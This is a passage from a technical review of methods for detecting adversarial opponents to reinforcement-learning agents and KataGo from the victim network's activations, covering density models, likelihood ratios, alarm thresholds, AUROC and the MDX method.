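The t-SNE map that Caulfield Curley and colleagues drew for the same game looked very different, with adversarial and normal activations overlapping heavily. They concluded that the attacks imitate normal behaviour, with small changes that disrupt the victim. They describe the earlier maps as showing adversarial activations spread "in and amongst" the normal and random ones, whereas Gleave and colleagues saw a clear separation. Both descriptions could be partly right if the adversary's points appear in every part of the map but rarely mix closely with the others.

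Differences in the data could explain much of the disagreement between the two maps. Gleave and colleagues mapped one victim at a time, while Caulfield Curley and colleagues pooled data from three victims. Separately trained networks can use the same unit for different things, so the strongest division in a map of the pooled data may well be between victims, with separate adversarial and normal patches inside each victim's region. Viewed as a whole, those six patches can look like a mixture of adversarial and normal activations.

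Their data set also paired every victim with all three adversaries, so in six of the nine pairings the adversary had trained against a different victim. Gleave and colleagues paired each victim only with the adversary trained against it, which is probably the most disruptive one. The victims in the pooled experiments won 55% of their games on average without a defence, so the attack failed in many of these games.

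Pooling probably doesn't fully explain the overlap. An adversarial goalkeeper has little time to get into a strange position in the first moments of a game, so some timesteps should overlap on any map. Caulfield Curley and colleagues also found that classifiers given one timestep at a time did only moderately well, even though a flexible classifier can learn to tell the three victims apart before it judges the opponent. Individual timesteps therefore probably overlap a good deal, even where the averages are far apart. Clear separation on a map doesn't guarantee that a detector will work, but one may still work despite heavy overlap, because flattening 128 dimensions into two can hide a real difference.

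A better comparison would, for each victim, fit the density model to some normal games and count how many timesteps against the adversary score lower than, say, 95% of timesteps in other normal games. Neither paper reports this count.

### A replication with weaker adversaries

Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* repeats the attack with newer, PyTorch-based training software and the same zoo victims. The new adversaries were mostly less successful. The blocker in You Shall Not Pass won 71% of games, down from 86%. In Sumo Humans, the three adversaries won 70%, 12% and 36%, all below the original rates. In Sumo Ants, the attack failed against every victim.

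The team fitted a Gaussian mixture to one victim's activations against a zoo agent, as Gleave and colleagues had done. The team reports weakly positive log-likelihoods for other zoo agents and says that the victim's activations against the adversary were "strongly unlikely" in most cases. The positive sign depends on the scale of the activations, so it means little by itself, but the ordering agrees with the original experiment. This agreement is useful confirmation because the team trained its own adversaries. It also suggests that an adversary can disturb the victim's network without winning nearly every game.

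The write-up does not identify the cases in which the adversary's activations were not so unlikely. Low likelihood might correlate with an attack's success if these were the unsuccessful sumo adversaries, but if they included successful ones, a detector would miss opponents it is meant to catch. The team also does not give a threshold or error rates. The victims are the same zoo agents, so the result does not extend the finding to new networks.

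In the replication's Kick and Defend games, an adversary won 81% of the time, but the kicker did not usually fall over. It seemed to forget to kick the ball and lost when time ran out. This bears on the worry that a low score merely records a fall, because a victim that fails this way has hundreds of timesteps in which an alarm could still help. The replication's control games, like the original ones, indicate that observations the victim never met in training are not enough to make it lose, although Safe RL Team suspected that adversaries win by creating them. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner won about 98% of games against the random player.

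### Activations inside KataGo

In the Go experiments, Wang and colleagues tried to find where in the network KataGo's misjudgement of cyclic (ring-shaped) groups of stones becomes visible, rather than modelling its normal activations.

The misjudgement is visible in KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning, which its network outputs along with suggested moves. In games that KataGo lost to the ring attack, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its group with a simple move until the adversary's move 189, after which the position was hopeless. Attacks seemed to work against KataGo with search only if the group was beyond saving at least three moves before its capture. An alarm triggered by a collapse in the estimate would therefore usually come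 too late.

An alarm triggered by high confidence would not work either, because KataGo is also very confident in ordinary games that it is winning easily. Wang and colleagues found that KataGo's prediction error was higher than in self-play until about 40 to 50 moves from the end, but calculating this error requires knowing who won. In some games, its estimate of its chance of winning swung wildly before settling, for example during a ko fight, in which the players repeatedly capture and recapture around one point. A detector could observe these swings during play, but only some of the lost games had them.

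To look inside the network, Wang and colleagues compared four pairs of almost identical positions. Each pair differed by the colour or place of one stone, or by the colours of two neighbouring stones. In three pairs, this change completed or broke a ring while leaving the best move and the safety of every group the same. The fourth pair was a control, in which the ring was broken on both boards. They ran the network without search, so any difference came from the network itself.

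KataGo's network is a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer has 256 channels, and each channel is a 19 × 19 grid with one activation per board point. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board when the ring was completed. The two clearest were labelled M4 and K15.

| Pair of positions | State of the group | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|
| Built by hand, ring complete or broken | Lost | Clear |
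| From a researcher's game against KataGo, ring complete or broken | Lost | Clear |
| Adapted from an adversary's game, ring complete or incomplete | Safe | Visible but fainter |
| From the same game, ring broken on both boards | Ring absent | Nothing unusual |

Earlier layers had no comparable differences. The control makes it unlikely that the two channels respond to just any moved stone. Wang and colleagues also compared KataGo with a later version trained on ring positions and found that the same channels had changed, which is further evidence that these channels are connected to the weakness. But the two versions diverged noticeably from about layer 16, and more sharply from layers 21 and 22, so the channels at layer 26 may reflect a mistake that begins earlier in the network.

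This localised signal is good for studying the vulnerability, but turning it into a detector would take several more steps. The researchers found it by comparing each position with an edited copy. A live game has no such copy, so a detector would need a baseline for the values M4 and K15 normally take across a wide range of positions, and Wang and colleagues examined only four pairs. A threshold would also have to account for the activations changing sign depending on whose turn it is.

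The channels also appear to respond to the ring more than to the danger, since they changed, though less, even when the group was safe. Rings are rare in normal play but do occur, so an alarm on M4 and K15 might flag an honest opponent. It might also miss an adversary that doesn't use rings. The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained, for example, induced KataGo to pass too early and end the game while behind.

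Retraining also makes detection harder because it changes the channels the detector would monitor and still leaves KataGo open to new ring attacks. The rings in the later attacks by Tseng and colleagues enclosed different arrangements of stones, so channel values measured on the original attack might not apply to them.

A general density model would avoid the need to choose channels in advance, but it could easily miss a signal this narrow. Layer 26 has 92,416 activations, so a single Gaussian with full covariance would need about 4.3 billion parameters. Averaging each channel over the board, as Wang and colleagues did in one of their checks, reduces the layer to 256 numbers and should preserve a change that covers the whole board. If those averages were independent and followed bell curves, their squared Mahalanobis distance from the centre would average 256 in normal play, with a standard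 deviation of about 23. Moving both M4 and K15 to three standard deviations from their means would raise the squared distance by only 16, well within its ordinary variation. An engineer watching just those two channels would see both that far out by chance about seven times in a million, but would have to know about the attack already to pick them.

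## Telling an adversarial opponent from an unfamiliar one

A density model measures how much a victim's activations differ from those in normal games, but an operator wants to know whether the opponent is exploiting the victim. Here, an opponent is off-distribution if the activations it causes are improbable under the model of normal play, and harmful if the victim loses to it much more often than to a typical normal opponent. An opponent can have either property without the other.

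| | Not harmful | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Activations look normal | An old version of a training partner, which the victim has outgrown | A stronger player with a familiar style, or an adversary that stays close to normal play |
| Activations look unusual | The random player in You Shall Not Pass | The adversarial blocker in You Shall Not Pass |

In the tests by Gleave and colleagues, odd play alone was seldom enough to win, and in You Shall Not Pass, opponents that caused more unusual activations in the victim were not consistently more dangerous. The zoo blocker causes the most ordinary activations and wins nearly half of its games, while the random player causes far more unusual ones and wins almost none. The adversary causes activations only slightly more unusual than the random player does, yet it wins most of its games. Ranking these three opponents by the log-likelihood of the activations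 would therefore make the random player look more dangerous than the zoo blocker.

The random and motionless players did much better in Kick and Defend, but this is not necessarily a counterexample, because a kicker can fail to score on its own. Caulfield Curley and colleagues recorded some games that ended after a single timestep because the kicker fell over. A fair measure of harm would subtract the games that the kicker would have lost with no goalkeeper present, and neither paper reports that figure.

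Odd play alone is not enough to beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tested several simple hand-written attacks, and all of them did much worse than the trained adversary that induces KataGo to pass too early. Without search, KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games against that adversary. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo misjudges these positions because they are so unlike the ones in its self-play games. If so, unfamiliarity is part of the cause, but the attacker still had to find the particular unfamiliar positions that trigger the mistake.

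### From unusual activations to an adversary

One can set out the case for a density-based alarm in three steps:

1. Adversaries cause unusual activations.
2. This opponent is causing unusual activations.
3. Therefore this opponent is probably an adversary.

The evidence for step 1 is fairly good for the adversaries that two teams trained, but it does not cover stealthier ones. Step 2 is a measurement, although the result depends on which normal games the designer used to fit the model. Step 3 does not follow from the other two without a further premise, that benign opponents seldom cause unusual activations. This premise is false for the random player and for the other normal opponents in Sumo Humans.

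Caulfield Curley and colleagues, whose classifier also confused random with adversarial play, argue that random opponents hardly matter because trained agents seek reward, which random play rarely earns, and people have no reason to play at random. This argument is reasonable for random players, but it doesn't address beginners or skilled people with an unusual style, who are much more likely opponents.

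Bayes' rule shows what the argument lacks. Write $A$ for an adversarial opponent, $B$ for a benign one and $x$ for the recorded activations. Then

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \cdot \frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the odds, before the game starts, that the opponent is an adversary. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the activations are against an adversary and against a benign opponent. A density model of normal play estimates only the denominator. If activations are rare in normal play but even rarer against adversaries, they are evidence that the opponent is benign, however low their log-likelihood under the density model.

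When estimating how strongly a low score indicates an adversary, the benign group should include unfamiliar opponents. Suppose that 50% of adversaries, 50% of unfamiliar benign opponents and 1% of familiar benign opponents score below some threshold. If one benign opponent in ten is unfamiliar, 5.9% of all benign opponents score below it, and a score below the threshold multiplies the odds of an adversary by about 8.5. Leaving out the unfamiliar opponents would give a factor of 50.

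Now suppose the operator already knows that the opponent is not a normal one, and wants to know whether it is adversarial or merely unfamiliar ($U$). The odds become

$$\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(U \mid x)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(U)} \cdot \frac{p_A(x)}{p_U(x)}.$$

The density of normal play does not appear in this formula at all, so a better model of normal play would not help.

### When low density is the best possible test

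The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that a threshold on the likelihood ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false alarm rate, as *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains for anomaly detection in general. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) derives the same ratio using Bayes' rule and notes that the density of the anomalies is hard to obtain.

A threshold on normal density alone can do as well as the likelihood ratio, but only if low density ranks all points in the same order as the ratio does (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025, *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*). This happens if the anomalies are uniform, meaning that $p_A(x)$ is the same constant $c$ everywhere, because $c/p_B(x)$ rises whenever $p_B(x)$ falls. Low density would also be the best possible test if normal activations formed one bell-shaped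 cluster and adversarial activations formed a wider cluster with the same centre and proportions.

A density threshold can also be a very bad test. *FLatS* (2023) gives a one-dimensional example whose numbers correspond to normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and anomalies with a standard deviation of 0.1, both centred at 0. The normal density is higher at 0 than at 1, so the threshold treats 0 as safer. But 0 is ten times as probable among the anomalies as among the normal data, while 1 is about $3 \times 10^{20}$ times as probable among the normal data as among the anomalies. The threshold would have the same problem with an adversary that held the victim's activations close to their average.

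*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) shows that scoring by density is equivalent to training an ideal classifier to separate normal data from uniform noise. For tanh units, uniform noise would mean that each unit takes any value between −1 and 1, independently of the others. No opponent could cause this. In a feed-forward victim, the second layer's outputs are a fixed function of the first layer's, so nearly every combination of the two layers' outputs is impossible against any opponent. The theory therefore does not show that a density threshold is the best test for real adversaries, although the threshold may still work well.

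### Uniform in which coordinates?

There is a further problem with assuming a uniform alternative. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that density depends on the coordinates in which someone chooses to describe the data. If an invertible function $f$ gives each point $x$ a new label $f(x)$, the density of the relabelled data is

$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\left|\det \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}.$$

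The density rises where $f$ squeezes points together and falls where it spreads them apart. The new labels contain the same information as the old ones, but the points can rank differently by density.

The victim in You Shall Not Pass uses a function of this kind, tanh, to turn each hidden unit's weighted sum $u$ into its output. An engineer could record either the sum or the output, since each determines the other. Suppose that in normal play $u$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

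| Weighted sum | Output | Log-density of the sum | Log-density of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 0.964 | −2.9 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 0.995 | −5.4 | −0.8 |

The density of the sums is about 90 times lower at 3 than at 0. After tanh, the output for a sum of 3 has a slightly higher density than the output for a sum of 0, because tanh squeezes all large sums into a narrow band just below 1. Gleave suggested that an adversary may drive some features far above their usual size. Whether a density model of a tanh network would detect this could depend on whether the engineer recorded the sums or the outputs.

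A uniform alternative has the same weakness. If the outputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the sums cluster around 0, so the distribution is uniform in one description but not in the other. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem because switching descriptions multiplies $p_A$ and $p_B$ by the same factor, which cancels.

Le Lan and Dinh prove more generally that, for almost any scoring of the points, some relabelling gives each point a density equal to its score. They also prove that in two or more dimensions, a relabelling can swap the densities of a normal point and an anomaly while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Both results hold even for a perfect density model, so more data would not remove the problem.

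These are worst cases, and nobody designs a victim's network to mislead a detector. Evidence from image classifiers suggests that density can work reasonably well in the coordinates a network happens to learn. Järve and colleagues modelled the density of a classifier's internal features and matched leading detection methods on a standard benchmark. They trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection. A random CIFAR-100 photograph scored as more unusual than a random CIFAR-10 photograph 87% of the time. When they trained on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar collection, the figure was 73%.

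Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, are much more sceptical. They trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether the Mahalanobis distance of its features could detect photographs of dogs. It did barely better than chance, because the network had learned nothing that separated dogs from cats. In larger networks, measuring the distance along only the most useful directions in feature space improved detection by over 10 percentage points on average. But choosing those directions required examples of the anomaly, and directions that helped detect one kind of anomaly made others harder to detect.

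Both sets of figures come from tests on new kinds of photograph, so they don't predict how well a detector would recognize adversarial opponents in a game. The finding about directions still suggests that a detector tuned on one adversary may miss another.

### Flagging whatever the victim cannot handle

A defender of density models could answer that the opponent's intent does not matter. On this view, the detector should alert the operator whenever the victim faces a situation it cannot handle competently, whether the opponent is an attacker or a beginner.

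Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) make this case for image classifiers in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They define a model's scope as the inputs on which it is correct, and argue that a monitor should reject everything else. Using the known labels, they simulated a perfect detector of off-distribution images for 54 combinations of network and anomaly. With images of new classes, the perfect detector missed a median of more than 7% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier also makes mistakes on ordinary images. With altered images, such as blurred or adversarially modified ones, it missed more errors and rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

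Research on aircraft that land by camera has since taken up the idea. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) recommends judging monitors by whether they predict the deployed model's errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a monitor that reads the network's internal representation and rejects an image if the features that the network's output relies on are absent. A density model of activations also uses the network's internal state, but it measures how rare the whole pattern is instead of checking for particular features.

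The agent's competence is a better target for a monitor than the opponent's novelty, but a density score does not measure competence. The runner in You Shall Not Pass nearly always beats the random player, so a competence monitor should not flag that opponent. Competence is also harder to define in a game than in photo classification, because a single step by the runner has no correct label and a loss may only mean that the opponent was better.

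Some mistakes are clear enough to block directly. Wang and colleagues defended KataGo against the passing attack with a hard-coded rule that limits when it may pass, based on a search for territory that is certain to be safe. The rule works without identifying the opponent, but the engineers had to know what the mistake was and understand Go well enough to write the rule.

If the only response to a detection is to stop the game and call an engineer, it is less important to know whether the opponent is adversarial or just unfamiliar. The distinction matters more if the victim responds by ignoring the opponent's movements, because that helps only against an adversary whose attack depends on the victim seeing them.

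Guérin and colleagues fitted a simple monitor with and without the training images that the classifier had got wrong. Leaving them out raised the share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of the monitor's rejections were correct either way. This suggests an easy change in You Shall Not Pass, which is to fit the density model only to games that the runner won. That would keep most falls out of the normal data and bring the model slightly closer to measuring competence.

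### What makes an opponent adversarial

If the operator does need to tell adversaries from unfamiliar benign opponents, the two must differ in some detectable way. Adversaries are usually defined by how they came about. Gleave and colleagues adopt an earlier account of adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has "intentionally designed to cause the model to make a mistake". This definition works well for labelling opponents in an experiment, where the experimenter knows how each one was made. But an opponent's training history affects the victim only through how the opponent plays. If a benign opponent happened to follow the same policy as an adversary, the victim's activations would have the same distribution against both, and no detector that reads them could do better than chance.

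Another possible definition of an adversary is an opponent that wins without touching the victim. This describes the original adversarial blocker, but not the later one that lay on the ground and tripped a retrained runner. The definition doesn't apply to Go. In the robot games, whether an opponent meets it depends partly on the rules. Bansal and colleagues counted a sumo game as a tie if a player fell before its opponent touched it. Gleave and colleagues changed the rule so that an attack without contact could win.

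One could also use the opponent's record, and define an adversary as an opponent that beats the victim but loses to players the victim beats. The Go adversary fits this definition, since it loses to amateurs. But so does every fixed choice in rock-paper-scissors, and a victim cannot see its opponent's other results during a game.

The table applies these definitions to three difficult cases.

| Opponent | Trained to beat this victim | Wins without contact | Beats this victim but loses to weaker players |
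|---|---|---|---|
| Strong human with a new style | No, unless they prepared for this victim | Depends on the game | No |
| Clumsy beginner | No | Only if the victim blunders | Yes, if the beginner wins regularly |
| Exploiter who plays sensibly | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |

Defining an adversary by its training is hard to apply to human players. A professional who studies a program's past games to find a weakness is doing by hand what reinforcement learning did for the adversaries. A beginner who stumbled on a winning trick would win like an adversary without having trained to beat the program.

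Sensible exploiters exist, at least in cooperative games. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, wanted to find weaknesses in agents that share a reward with their partner. An adversary that simply minimises this reward can resort to sabotage, for instance by standing in front of the plates in a cooking game. To rule that out, they require each adversary's policy to be the best possible response to at least one partner it might have had:

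$$\max_{\pi_i} O_i(\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_m) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \exists\, \pi'_{-i} : \pi_i \in \mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i}).$$

Here $O_i$ is the adversary's objective, in this case a low score for the victim, and $\mathrm{BR}(\pi'_{-i})$ is the set of policies that score highest with partners who play $\pi'_{-i}$. Their algorithm, Rational Policy Gradient, enforces the requirement by adding a training partner called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with its manipulator, which adjusts its own play so that the habits the adversary learns will lead to a low score when it plays with the victim.

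Lauffer and colleagues tested a victim trained by self-play in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a cramped kitchen. The victim scored 240 with a copy of itself and 4.6 with an adversarial partner. It had learned to expect cooks to walk around each other clockwise, and the adversary walked counterclockwise. A cook who had learned in a kitchen where everybody walks counterclockwise could play the same way with no attacker involved. The same policy would then count as adversarial or merely unfamiliar depending on its history. Lauffer and colleagues did not study the victim's activations, but no measurement of them could distinguish two partners that play identically.

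The requirement to play sensibly does not help with the robot games. In a zero-sum game, reducing the victim's reward is the same as increasing one's own, so an ideal adversary is a best response to the victim. An adversary that wins by lying on the floor therefore counts as rational.

A second attack in the same paper suggests a more useful definition, because it rewards the adversary for how much better another agent scores with it than the victim does. In a coin-collecting game, this attack reduced a self-play victim's reward from 0.98 to 0.16, while the attack without this comparison left it at 0.96. In a competitive game, the same comparison would help to separate a strong human, who beats most players of the victim's standard, from an exploiter that most of them could handle. Another test is to hide the opponent's position from the victim, which should hurt the victim against a strong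 human but help it against an opponent that wins by confusing it. Both tests need extra games or extra players, so they are better suited to labelling opponents in a laboratory than to detecting them during play.

### Detecting new opponents from results or events

Some agents detect new opponents without using a network's activations. Yang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents*, describe a method called Bayes-ToMoP. It keeps a library of strategies that an opponent might use, along with a trained response to each. After every game, it updates its probability $\beta(j)$ that the opponent is using strategy $j$:

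$$\beta(j) \leftarrow \frac{P(r \mid j, \pi)\,\beta(j)}{\sum_{j'} P(r \mid j', \pi)\,\beta(j')},$$

where $r$ is the result of the game and $\pi$ is the agent's own policy. This is the full comparison that a density model cannot make, because the library supplies a likelihood for every strategy in it. A strategy outside the library has no likelihood, so Bayes-ToMoP resorts to a threshold. If its win rate over recent games falls below a set level, which was 0.7 in the experiments, it infers that the opponent is new and learns a response.

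Yang and colleagues tested this in two small grid games. The opponent began with a known strategy and switched at the 200th game to a new one the researchers had designed by hand. The agent soon detected the change and learned to beat the new strategy. Basing detection on a larger number of recent games made it more accurate but slower.

A threshold on results detects harm instead of novelty, so an opponent that plays strangely and loses will not trigger it. However, the agent has to lose some games first. The threshold also cannot distinguish an adversary from a strong newcomer, but this matters less because the agent responds to both by learning, which a victim with frozen weights cannot do.

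An agent can also look for events that contradict the known rules. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Monopoly player that predicts the next state of the board from the rules it knows and compares the prediction with what it observes. For example, a player with 500 in cash who pays a jail fine of 50 should have 450 left. If the player has 477 instead, the agent infers that the fine is now 23.

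An outside team tested the agent on more than 60 changes to the game, which it grouped by type and difficulty. The agent detected the change in every trial in eight of the nine groups and in 80% of trials in the ninth, with no false alarms. Adversarial policies should be much harder to detect because they break no rules, while a changed rule produces events that were impossible under the old ones. Thai and colleagues acknowledge that their agent does not model opponents' strategies, so it has no direct way to detect a change in how an opponent plays.

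Combining a win-rate threshold with a density model would at least exclude the random player in You Shall Not Pass, which is unusual but loses, but it would still flag a strong human with a new style.

### The missing experiment

The existing experiments contain too few benign opponents to show whether activations can separate adversarial play from unfamiliar play. Gleave and colleagues used at most a few normal opponents per game, plus the random player. Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on the same goalkeepers, so good results could come from recognising those goalkeepers. A more informative experiment would hold out whole opponents, using none of a test opponent's games to fit the detector or choose its settings.

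For each victim, the test set would need four kinds of opponent:

- Unfamiliar benign opponents that usually lose, such as early checkpoints from other training runs.
- Unfamiliar benign opponents that often win, such as strong agents trained with different rewards or different partners. In Go, human players and other programs could fill this group.
- Successful adversaries from several training methods, including ones that stay close to normal play.
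- Failed adversaries, such as those trained against a different victim, which share the history of an attacker but do little damage.

Comparing adversaries with benign opponents that have similar win rates would prevent a detector from succeeding merely by detecting that the victim is falling over. Experimenters should also compare adversaries and benign opponents that make the victim's observations equally unusual. If the activations were still less likely against the adversaries, they would contain some sign of exploitation beyond novelty. The original adversaries received a slightly lower score than the random player, which weakly suggests such a sign, but a single random player is a limited control.

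The number of opponents matters more than the number of games when estimating the false alarm rate for unfamiliar opponents. Kick and Defend has two normal goalkeepers besides the one used to fit the density model. Even if neither triggered an alarm in thousands of games, the false alarm rate among similar goalkeepers could be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit below 5% would require testing 59 independent benign opponents with no alarms.

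Benign opponents also take more compute to train than adversaries, since each zoo agent trained for at least 34 times as long. Using saved checkpoints from a single training run would take less compute, but checkpoints tend to play alike, so 59 of them would provide much weaker evidence than 59 separately trained agents.

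## Choosing the point at which to raise an alarm

A density model gives each timestep a score, and the alarm goes off when that score passes a chosen threshold. In this section, a higher score means more unusual activations, as with a negative log-likelihood or a Mahalanobis distance. The per-timestep false alarm rate is the share of timesteps against benign opponents that score above the threshold, and the per-timestep detection rate is the same share for adversaries. Because a game has many timesteps, even a low per-timestep false alarm rate can produce a false alarm in most games against benign opponents. The next section addresses this problem.

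### Thresholds from held-out games

The simplest method is to score some normal games that played no part in fitting the model, sort the scores, and place the threshold near the top. Suppose there are $n$ held-out scores and the engineer sets the threshold at the $k$-th highest. If the next normal score comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. Ignoring ties, the probability of a false alarm is therefore

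$$P(\text{false alarm}) = \frac{k}{n+1}.$$

With 999 scores and $k = 10$, the false alarm rate is 1%. The argument holds even if activations don't follow a bell curve or the density model is poor. A poor model detects fewer adversarial opponents, but its false alarm rate is the same. Statisticians call methods built on this argument conformal.

The 1% false-alarm rate is an average over the sets of held-out scores that the engineer might have collected. For any one set of 999 independent scores, the true rate would usually be between about 0.5% and 1.7%. With fewer than 99 scores, the average rate is above 1% even if the engineer sets the threshold at the highest score.

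Timesteps from the same game are too alike to count as independent scores. Taking one random timestep from each held-out game avoids this problem, but it leaves few scores. Even if all of the roughly 109 games recorded for one goalkeeper in Kick and Defend were used, setting the threshold at the highest score would give a false alarm rate of 0.9% on average, and the true rate could easily be as high as 3%.

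### Thresholds from a formula

An alarm threshold can be set from a theoretical distribution, without held-out games. If normal activations follow a single Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with a known mean and covariance, one can subtract the mean, rotate the axes to directions in which the activations vary independently, and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then a sum of $d$ squared independent standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For 128 activations, its mean is 128, and a threshold of 155 would flag about 5% of normal cases.

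The mean and covariance are estimates, and the formula does not account for their errors. As calculated earlier, new normal timesteps have an average squared distance of about 147 if the Gaussian is fitted to 1,000 independent points. A threshold of 155 would then flag about 32% of them instead of 5%. If the data were equivalent to only 250 independent points, the same threshold would flag more than 99%. Both percentages assume perfectly Gaussian activations and could be higher on real data. Setting the threshold from held-out scores avoids this problem because those scores already include the effect of the fitting errors.

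A Gaussian mixture has no equally simple formula for the threshold. An engineer could draw artificial timesteps from the fitted mixture and set the threshold at a quantile of their scores, but these timesteps would reproduce any errors in how the mixture models normal play.

A recent controller for a particle accelerator shows how much the choice can matter. Saxena and Scheinker (2026), in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, combine a reinforcement learning policy with a slower but more robust controller that relies only on a measured score of beam quality. Both can set the strengths of 22 magnets. At each step, a separate neural network compresses 16,000 measurements of the beam into three numbers, $z$. The system then computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of $z$ from the training data and switches controllers if it exceeds a threshold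 $\tau$:

$$\text{controller} = \begin{cases} \text{learned policy}, & d_M^2 \le \tau, \\ \text{robust fallback}, & d_M^2 > \tau. \end{cases}$$

In simulation, the researchers moved one magnet by up to a metre, a change absent from the policy's training. The distance rose from roughly 2–4 under typical training conditions to about 5–6 when they moved the magnet furthest.

If $z$ followed the standard three-dimensional Gaussian that Saxena and Scheinker use as their reference, 5% of squared distances would exceed 7.8, or 2.8 unsquared. Neither number would work well as a threshold here. If the reported values are squared distances, 7.8 is too high to detect the moved magnet. If they are unsquared, 2.8 falls in the middle of the range for normal conditions. Saxena and Scheinker instead propose choosing $\tau$, which they call a calibration parameter, from the distances in the training data.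 With a lower $\tau$, the controller switches to the fallback earlier, while a higher one may delay a necessary switch. They do not specify a value or report error rates in the main text. The controller also monitors its surroundings through a separate network, so it illustrates how to set a threshold but provides no evidence about a victim's own activations.

### What AUROC leaves out

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more adversaries. How quickly detection falls depends on how the scores are distributed, as two hypothetical detectors illustrate. Both have normal scores that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Against an adversary, the first detector's scores all rise by 1.5. The second detector's scores jump far above the normal range at 72% of timesteps and are unchanged at the rest.

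| Per-timestep false alarm rate | Detection with a small shift everywhere | Detection with a large jump at 72% of timesteps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59% | 75% |
| 5% | 44% | 73% |
| 1% | 20% | 72% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 72% |

Researchers often summarise such a table in one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. The 87% that Järve and colleagues reported for photographs is an AUROC.

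Both invented detectors have an AUROC of 0.86. For an operator who can tolerate false alarms at only one timestep in a thousand, the first is nearly useless and the second is very good. AUROC gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including false alarm rates of 30% or 60% that nobody would accept.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't show whether a particular threshold will produce the intended false alarm rate. Adding 100 to every score would leave the AUROC unchanged, but an alarm with a fixed threshold would go off constantly.

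Pooling timesteps can also inflate the AUROC. If activations become more unusual late in any game, and games against adversaries last longer, then adversarial timesteps will score higher on average even if the adversary has no effect on the activations at any given timestep. Comparing scores from the same point in the game would remove this bias.

### One Gaussian per action

The most fully specified alarm of this kind for reinforcement learning is MDX, the method in *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. It suits agents that choose from a short list of actions, as in Atari video games. It works as follows:

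1. Let the trained agent play normally, and record each state $s$, the action chosen, and the outputs $f(s)$ of the network's second-to-last layer.
2. For each action $c$, compute the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of the outputs recorded when the agent chose that action.
3. For a new state, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance to each action's Gaussian and keep the smallest:

$$M(s) = \min_c \,(f(s)-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma_c^{-1}(f(s)-\mu_c).$$

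4. Raise an alarm if $M(s)$ exceeds the value that a chi-squared variable would exceed with probability $\alpha$, the nominal false alarm rate.

In the Atari tests of trained agents, the researchers used principal component analysis to reduce the layer's outputs to 50 dimensions, keeping the directions in which the data vary most. With $\alpha = 5\%$, this gives a threshold of 67.5.

The proof in the paper treats the smallest distance as chi-squared, but this is not quite right. Suppose the features of a normal state really come from the Gaussian for action $a$. The distance to that Gaussian, $d_a(s)$, is chi-squared, and the smallest distance can only be equal or lower. With $\tau$ as the threshold,

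$$P(M(s) > \tau) \le P(d_a(s) > \tau) = \alpha.$$

If the Gaussian assumption holds and the estimates are accurate, the threshold gives fewer false alarms than stated and more misses than necessary. Consider one feature and two actions, with standard deviations of 1 and means of 0 and 2. A nominal 5% threshold flags values more than 1.96 away from both means. A state from the first action is flagged if its value is below −1.96, but a value equally far above 0 is not flagged because it is close to the second action's mean. The real false alarm rate is about 2.5%. If the means were very far apart, it would be close to 5%.

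MDX also has a robust version for cases where the supposedly normal data already contain anomalies. A few extreme points can stretch an ordinary covariance estimate so much that similar points no longer look extreme. The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant, which looks for the most compact subset of the data, the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. It estimates the mean and covariance from that subset, so points far outside it have little influence.

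### The Atari results

The researchers tested both versions on six Atari games, using balanced sets in which half of the states were anomalies. If $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, both per state, the accuracy on such a set is

$$A = \frac{D + (1 - F)}{2}.$$

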